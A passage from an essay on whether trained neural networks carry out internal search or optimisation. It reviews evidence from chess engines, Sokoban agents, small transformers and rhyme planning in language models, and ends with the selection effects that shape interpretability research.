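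A system can sometimes predict what an optimiser will do without optimising anything itself. A commuter who has seen a navigation app recommend the ring road on the last fifty mornings can predict, without comparing any routes, that it will do so again. A supermarket can forecast tomorrow's milk sales from last week's, even though thousands of shoppers will each decide what to buy. In both cases, the behaviour follows patterns that are simpler than the process that produces it.

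Those regularities may not cover every case. If a model could predict a perfect 3-SAT solver's answer for every formula, it would be solving 3-SAT. Predicting a perfect optimiser exactly is the same problem as doing the optimiser's task, so it requires search if and only if that task does. Predicting people is usually easier because people are imperfect and the predictions can be approximate, but the model may also have to learn which mistakes people make.

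So modelling people is not an independent reason to expect search. It passes the question on to the task that the people are doing. A model that predicts which of two familiar remedies a judge will grant might need only a few facts about the case. If it has to predict how a skilled lawyer would answer an argument that nobody has made before, something like the lawyer's own weighing of replies becomes more useful. (A weaker version of the argument, that human-made training data favours models of humans, applies to nearly everything. People also supplied the labels for ImageNet, and image networks learned to match them without any evident model of the people.)

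### What competence can prove

Some features of a model do follow from its performance. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem of this kind about agents that pursue goals in an environment. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other;
- the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes;
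- someone can give the agent a goal made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences;
- the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by making the agent choose between two goals. Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot will push it ten times, but must first choose a goal: that the door opens at most *k* times, or that it opens more than *k* times. With *k* = 6, "at most" has a 35 per cent chance, so a competent robot chooses "more than". With *k* = 7, "at most" has a 62 per cent chance, so the robot switches to that. Someone who sees only the robot's choices can conclude that the door opens roughly seven times in ten.

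By asking for many such bets, an observer can estimate the probability *p* of every transition with an error of at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when *n* = 101 and 0.024 when *n* = 1,001. Even with an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.071 when *n* = 1,001. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

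Later work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tests. It also proves that an agent that cannot see everything must preserve in memory the distinctions those tests depend on.

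This argument validly infers what an agent contains from how well it performs, and it differs from the inference about missing rules in both premise and conclusion. Its premise is that the agent has been measured to succeed at a broad family of goals, all written in a formal language, so none of them is hard to specify. Its conclusion is that the agent's policy contains certain *information*. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they have proved that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Even a large enough lookup table would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could extract the probabilities from it.

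A defender could add that the table would be far too large. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with *n*, so an agent that can pursue all of them must use some general method. This is a strong argument against memorisation, but like the diversity model, it leaves open whether that method compares candidates or calculates the answer directly.

The theorem also depends on long sequences of subgoals. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the next state while its policy reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities. A model that predicts the result of a court case gives one answer and stops, so its task is closer to a next-state goal than to a sequence of a thousand subgoals. Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. If a network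 can predict rulings from the type of claim and the court, its success does not show that it represents how the dispute would unfold under a different ruling.

### Two rulings and two poems

The inference from missing rules treats the following four cases alike, but the features above separate them.

A landlord claims three months' unpaid rent, and the tenant admits owing it and offers no defence. Courts have decided thousands of such claims, and the same few facts matter in nearly all of them, so the effective number of instances is small. The court can check separately whether the lease is valid, whether the rent is unpaid and whether the landlord gave proper notice. The order will not change the law for anyone else. A direct policy should handle a routine ruling like this well.

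Suppose a company's delivery drones fly low over a garden, and the owner's trespass claim reaches an appeal court in a country where no court has considered drones. The judges could hold that every flight over the garden is a trespass, that only flights below a certain height are, or that only flights that disturb the owner are. Each rule has to fit earlier decisions about aircraft and overhanging cranes, and adjusting a rule to fit the aircraft cases may make it conflict with the crane cases. Each rule would also lead to different consequences. If the judges pick a height, companies will fly just above it, and the next dispute may be about noise. It is therefore useful for the judges to compare several rules before settling on one, although their predictions about companies may be poor.

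A model could plausibly write a free-verse poem about a river line by line, without weighing alternatives. It needs only one of countless possible poems, and knowledge of rhythm and imagery carries over from other subjects. The constraints are soft, and later lines can adapt to earlier ones. If a heron appears in line 4, line 5 can follow it. An early choice rarely rules out a decent continuation, though comparing drafts might still help produce an exceptional poem.

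**A sonnet with a fixed rhyme scheme.** The request is the same, except that the poem must be a Shakespearean sonnet, whose 14 lines form seven rhyming pairs. A line ending in "silver" is hard to rhyme. Suppose that one in a hundred otherwise suitable lines rhymes where it should. A writer who ignored rhyme while drafting would need about 100 attempts for each pair, or 700 for the poem. Thinking of the rhyming word first and writing towards it takes much less work, and researchers have reported seeing a language model do this. The model could compare several words before choosing one, but it might also go straight to one through learned associations between sounds and meanings.

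| Case | Are instances diverse after allowing for shared structure? | Do consequences branch? | Do constraints interact? | Does it help to predict people who are optimising? | Reason to expect search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine ruling | No | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Weak |
| Novel appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as companies responding to the rule | Fairly strong |
| Free-verse poem | Partly | Weakly | Weakly | A little, to anticipate readers | Weak |
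| Sonnet | Partly | Yes, because a line ending limits later lines | Yes | A little, to anticipate readers | Moderate |

The novel appeal and the free-verse poem are about equally hard to specify, but there is considerably more reason to expect search in the appeal. Quality is equally hard to specify in the sonnet and the free-verse poem. The sonnet differs only in having an additional requirement that anyone can write down, and that requirement strengthens the case for search.

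These ratings are for producing a good answer, but a model may be given an easier version of the task, such as predicting whether an appeal will succeed. If 80 per cent of novel appeals fail, a model that always predicts "dismissed" is right on 80 per cent of them. There is far less room for this kind of shortcut when the model has to write the judgment, which needs a rule that fits the precedents and reasons that answer both sides.

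## Where internal search has been found in trained networks

Researchers can sometimes find out whether a network searches by taking it apart. They have done this mostly with networks that play games, and more recently with language models that write rhymes. A system built around a network can compare candidates in three places:

- in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between its input and its output;
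- in written reasoning, when a language model writes out possible answers and weighs them before settling on one;
- in an outer program that runs the network repeatedly and picks from the results.

The debate about mesa-optimisers is mostly about search in activations, which is also the hardest kind to detect. Programmers write the search in the outer program, so it is not learned. Written reasoning is less clear-cut, because the model produces it and training shapes it, but anyone can read the candidates in it.

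### Chess with and without an outer program

The rules of chess fit on a page. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play by learning from a search program's answers. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. This is amortised optimisation, because Stockfish did the searching before the network played a game.

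A program chooses each move by running the trained network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and playing the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required it to play every move of the solution correctly. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it cannot have solved most of them by memorizing the position.

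Ruoss and colleagues describe this as playing without explicit search, but the outer program does compare candidates, one move deep. They also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on it, with and without their usual tree search:

| System | What the outer program does | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Scores each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
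| AlphaZero's move-suggesting network | Plays the top suggestion | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with tree search | Explores many lines of play | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's move-suggesting network | Plays the top suggestion | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with tree search | Explores many lines of play | 2858 | 99.6% |

Tree search raises Leela's rating by 566 points, so Leela with search should score about 96 per cent in games against Leela without it. Whatever Leela's network does in a single pass is therefore far from a substitute for tree search.

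Ruoss and colleagues did not examine whether their network looks ahead internally or estimates directly from patterns on the board. They compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The eight-layer network solved 79.5 per cent of a smaller set of puzzles and the two-layer network solved 54.7 per cent, but the 32-layer network did no better than the eight-layer one. Either a shallow internal search or a direct method that needs several steps could explain these results.

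### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internals of Leela's move-suggesting network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could trace which squares' activations stored information.

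They started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and kept only those that Leela itself solved. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move while it is choosing the knight's. (The researchers counted each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.)

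Three experiments suggested that it does. In the first, the researchers altered a detail of each position so that the first move was no longer best. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying the layer 10 activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, copying the activations for the most important square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower the probability from 50 to 37 per cent.

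The second experiment concerned attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to move information between squares. One attention component often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. When the researchers cut that one connection, out of about 1.5 million, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In the third experiment, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

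This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead, but following one line of play is different from comparing several. Jenner and colleagues said that comparing lines might be called search, and that they had not tested whether Leela does it.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested Leela on puzzles with two lines of play that it was about equally likely to choose. Disrupting the activations for the square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to begin the other line. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, although the probe for that move was not very accurate.

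Part of the effect on the other line is unavoidable, because the network's probabilities must add up to 100 per cent and lowering one raises the others. An image classifier likewise becomes more confident in "cat" when the evidence for "dog" disappears. But Leela's support for each first move seems to depend partly on where that move leads, whereas a classifier's labels aren't steps in a sequence. Leela's output is therefore more than a highest-scoring label, and the network probably compares at least two lines within a single pass. Cruz was more cautious, saying the experiments could not settle whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

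Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer version of Leela down into features and traced which ones supported each candidate move. In one position, White's queen could give checkmate at once, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. They traced the lower probability for checkmate to features that gave too much weight to a defensive concern about a pawn. They also found that the pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. Search could produce this pattern, but one might also expect it without search, because Leela's design calculates a move's score only from the squares where the piece starts and lands.

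A network can also find the right move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. The same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. In the puzzles it got wrong, Leela still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found, but its later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers changed the activations to counter this tendency, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

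Leela also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the estimate was more favourable to Leela after the right move than after the move it chose, so a search that compared the two estimates would have picked the right move. Even a network with learned look-ahead therefore does not consistently choose the move with the better estimate. Leela seems to combine look-ahead with a tendency to choose safe moves, which is close to the mixture of heuristics and search-like abilities that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted.

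### Plans inside Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. The objective is compact. In a typical training set-up, the network gets 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for each step.

Several studies have examined the same recurrent network design, the DRC, which runs its three layers three times before each move. Training rewards the network for playing well but doesn't supply a model of how moves change the board. The network solves more levels if researchers make it wait a few steps before it moves, as one would expect if it were planning.

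In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as planning, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, which way the network would next push a box from there. Together, the readings usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

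To test whether the network acts on these routes, the researchers built 200 levels in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short one. When they altered the activations in the last layer to represent the long route, the network took it and solved the level 80.6 per cent of the time. Random changes of a similar size had this effect only 4.1 per cent of the time.

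The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less rigorous, because it comes from examples of plans forming. In some, routes grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time. In others, the network replaces an appealing but blocked route with a longer one. Bush and colleagues concluded that the process strongly resembles a search from both ends in parallel.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, agreed that the network has plans. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. But they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, in roughly the narrow sense of the word. They found no representation of how good a plan was and no sign that the network held several plans at once. The benefit of extra waiting time was also unrelated to how many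 possibilities A\* had to explore on the same level. Instead of searching, the network might keep improving one plan using heuristics.

The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism found by studying the network's weights. The network has groups of activations that act as maps of the board, with one or more for each direction. A high value at a square on the "right" map represents a planned push of a box to the right from that square. The weights start paths at the boxes and targets and extend them one square at a time. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace them. When two paths conflict, they inhibit each other and the stronger one remains.

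The researchers checked this account by erasing what the network had stored on its 59 path maps, which reduced the share of levels it solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing 37 other maps reduced it by 10.5 per cent. They also made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, and a network trained on 10 × 10 boards could then solve a 40 × 40 level.

This mechanism looks more like search than the 2024 results suggested, because partial routes compete and the network drops those that lose. But the competition depends on activation strength, and the researchers did not identify a separate score for each route's quality. Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimiser to represent its objective explicitly. The network does represent where the targets are, but it is debatable whether that meets this requirement.

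### Optimisation inside small transformers

Some transformers carry out a simple form of gradient descent when they run. In the earlier regression example, 1 gives 3, 2 gives 6 and the transformer has to predict what 5 gives. Gradient descent can start with a multiplier *w* of 0 and reduce the squared error on the two examples:

½(*w* − 3)² + ½(2*w* − 6)²

The slope of this error is 5*w* − 15. If each step subtracts a tenth of the slope from *w*, then *w* goes from 0 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, approaching the right answer of 3. The predictions for an input of 5 after these steps are 7.5, 11.25 and 13.1, approaching 15.

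Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that one layer of a simplified kind of attention can carry out such a step. Attention can multiply the new input by each example's input, weight the result by that example's output, and add everything up. For the first step, this gives

0.1 × (3 × 1 × 5 + 6 × 2 × 5) = 7.5,

the same prediction as gradient descent. They then trained small transformers on regression problems and found that the networks' predictions closely matched those of gradient descent. In a second paper that year, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues found signs of a similar process in transformers trained to predict sequences from simple, artificial systems.

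These networks are the clearest cases of optimisation for a known objective, since they reduce a squared error whose formula fits on one line. But they are weak evidence that trained networks compare candidates. The layer in the example computes an improved answer directly, without calculating the error of any prediction, and would reach 15 in one step if the step were a fifth of the slope. The networks were also small, and the researchers chose problems for which gradient descent works well.

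Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained another small transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a given endpoint. The network mainly works backwards from the endpoint. Because every point in a tree has only one parent, it can follow the parents up to the root without choosing between branches. The task may therefore not need search, although it sounds like search and Sandmann and colleagues mention the work as an example of learned search.

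### Rhymes in language models

People find it hard to say what makes a poem good, so evidence from poetry seems more relevant to tasks that are hard to specify. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model made by Anthropic, as it completed rhyming couplets. In one, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

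The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The same changes had no such effect at other points in the text, so the line break seemed to be where the model settled on its rhyme.

*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of planning. In forward planning, something the model represents early on determines a later word. In backward planning, the later word also affects the words that lead up to it. To test for backward planning, the researchers took a line the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and had the model complete the line without the one before it. If the model still produced "trick" more often than it did after comparable lines, the planned word must have affected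 the earlier words. In many models, the researchers could change the rhyme by steering activations, so forward planning is not unique to Claude.

Model size seems to matter. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests whether strengthening or weakening rhyme features changes the words *before* the rhyme. Those words changed more than they would through the ordinary randomness of generating text in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

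*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applied a stricter test to three families of open models, at more than ten sizes, and got a more negative result. In all three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But replacing the activations there showed that the rhyme depended on them in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept drawing on the last word of the first line. A probe alone can therefore be misleading, because it can detect information that the network does not use.

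*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) similarly concludes that models with up to 2.6 billion parameters choose the rhyme when they reach it. Interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 lines. They almost completely determined the next word but had no influence six words later.

The studies may disagree partly because they intervene in different ways. Adding a strong rhyme feature shows that a model *can* write towards a word, whereas replacing the activations at the line break tests whether the model normally relies on those activations to do so. An 8-billion-parameter model could pass the first test and fail the second.

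Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to plan, in the sense that it represents a word in advance and writes towards it. This does not show that it searches, because it could recall "rabbit" and "habit" through learned associations between sounds, much as a person thinks of "blue" after hearing "shoe". The model could be comparing the two words when both are active, but an image classifier can also have evidence for two labels at once. A counterpart to Cruz's chess experiment is missing. It would show that the model favours "rabbit" because of how well a line could lead up to it, and that it switches to "habit" if researchers disrupt that assessment.

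Rhyme is also much easier to specify than quality, and researchers chose couplets because they can check whether the lines rhyme. Even if a model searched for rhymes, we would still know little about whether it searches for a good image or an original subject.

### Where written reasoning helps

Language models can also search in the reasoning they write out. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes written reasoning as a loop in which a model proposes a path, develops it and checks it. If the model does this for several paths and chooses between them, it is generating and evaluating candidates in text that people can read.

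But written reasoning can help without any search. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared 14 language models' answers on 20 datasets with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning helped a lot with mathematics and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. Much of the improvement came from carrying out symbolic steps more accurately, as in long multiplication, and not necessarily from comparing answers.

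Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, found tasks on which written reasoning makes models worse. They looked for ones where deliberation also hurts people, such as recognising faces and learning an artificial grammar from examples. People do both tacitly. Someone who describes a face in words before choosing a photograph may lose details that the words leave out, and a model that reasons in text may have the same problem.

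Both studies date from 2024, when developers were just beginning to release models trained to write long reasoning. More recent results are still mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, longer reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant, because the model could reconsider an overly literal reading. On some other questions, including ones about everyday physics, the model sometimes began with the right answer and changed it to a wrong one after further reasoning.

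*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers on questions about what other people know, believe or intend. This may partly be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but limiting the length also helped, which suggests that some of the reasoning did harm. Models often started from one of the answer options and tried to justify it, and they did better when they had to reason before looking at the options. A text that discusses several options is therefore not always a record of a search, since the model may have favoured one from the start.

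*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students did six legal tasks. Those who used o1-preview, an early reasoning model, produced better work than those who used no AI. But no group used a similar model without written reasoning, so the trial could not show how much the reasoning contributed. A fairer test would give the same model the same cases with its reasoning switched on and off, and have lawyers grade the answers without knowing which was which. Fiction needs the same kind of test, because in Motwani and colleagues' experiment with short stories, an outer program chose between finished stories.

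### Sampling many answers

An outer program can search on almost any task, because it only needs a model that gives different answers on different attempts. Suppose a model's answers are acceptable 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of ten answers is acceptable is

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 89 per cent.

A program finds an acceptable answer 89 per cent of the time when it can test the answers, but only 20 per cent of the time when it has no test and picks at random. With a learned grader, its success rate falls between the two.

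Sampling makes it even harder to infer internal search from performance. A company's AI legal assistant might write five draft answers and show the customer only the best. The system as a whole compares drafts, but the network inside it might write each one with a direct policy, without searching internally.

### Why the findings cluster in puzzles

The best evidence of search or optimisation in activations comes from chess, Sokoban and regression, which all have compact specifications. But researchers chose these tasks partly because they are easy to study. Cruz, for example, gives as a reason for working on chess that one can evaluate a model's decisions precisely, whereas it is often ambiguous what a language model should do. The evidence therefore may not show that networks search mainly on tasks that are easy to specify.

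These methods depend on known answers. Researchers need to know the third move of a puzzle to train a probe for it, and they need a small change to the position that makes a different move best to test a square's importance. A legal dispute has no agreed "third move", and lawyers might disagree about whether changing one fact should change the ruling. A network could therefore compare three possible rulings internally without researchers being able to detect it using these methods.

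Some invented numbers show how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose that half of all networks search, whether or not their task has checkable answers. Researchers examine 20 networks with checkable tasks and detect search in 80 per cent of those that have it. They examine only two networks with other tasks, where they detect it 20 per cent of the time. On average they will report

20 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8

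cases of search on checkable tasks and

2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2

on the others. The published findings would favour checkable tasks by 40 to 1, although search was equally common in both groups.

Researchers also select cases within a task. Jenner and colleagues kept only about 2.5 per cent of their original puzzles, choosing those most likely to require look-ahead. This was a sensible way to show that look-ahead exists, but it cannot show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games. They also warned that chess might favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

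The clustering is therefore weak evidence about whether networks search when they write rulings or novels. Better evidence would come from looking equally hard for search in tasks with and without checkable answers, and comparing how often researchers find it. The vision networks provide a little evidence, because researchers have traced parts of them in detail without finding a stage that proposes and tests labels. But recognition has checkable answers too, so we still lack evidence about tasks without them.

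Researchers could start with the checkable parts of harder tasks. For example, they could test whether a model drafting a legal judgment represents a conflict with a precedent before it chooses a rule, and whether removing that representation changes its choice. As with rhyme, a positive result would apply only to the part of the task that someone can check.
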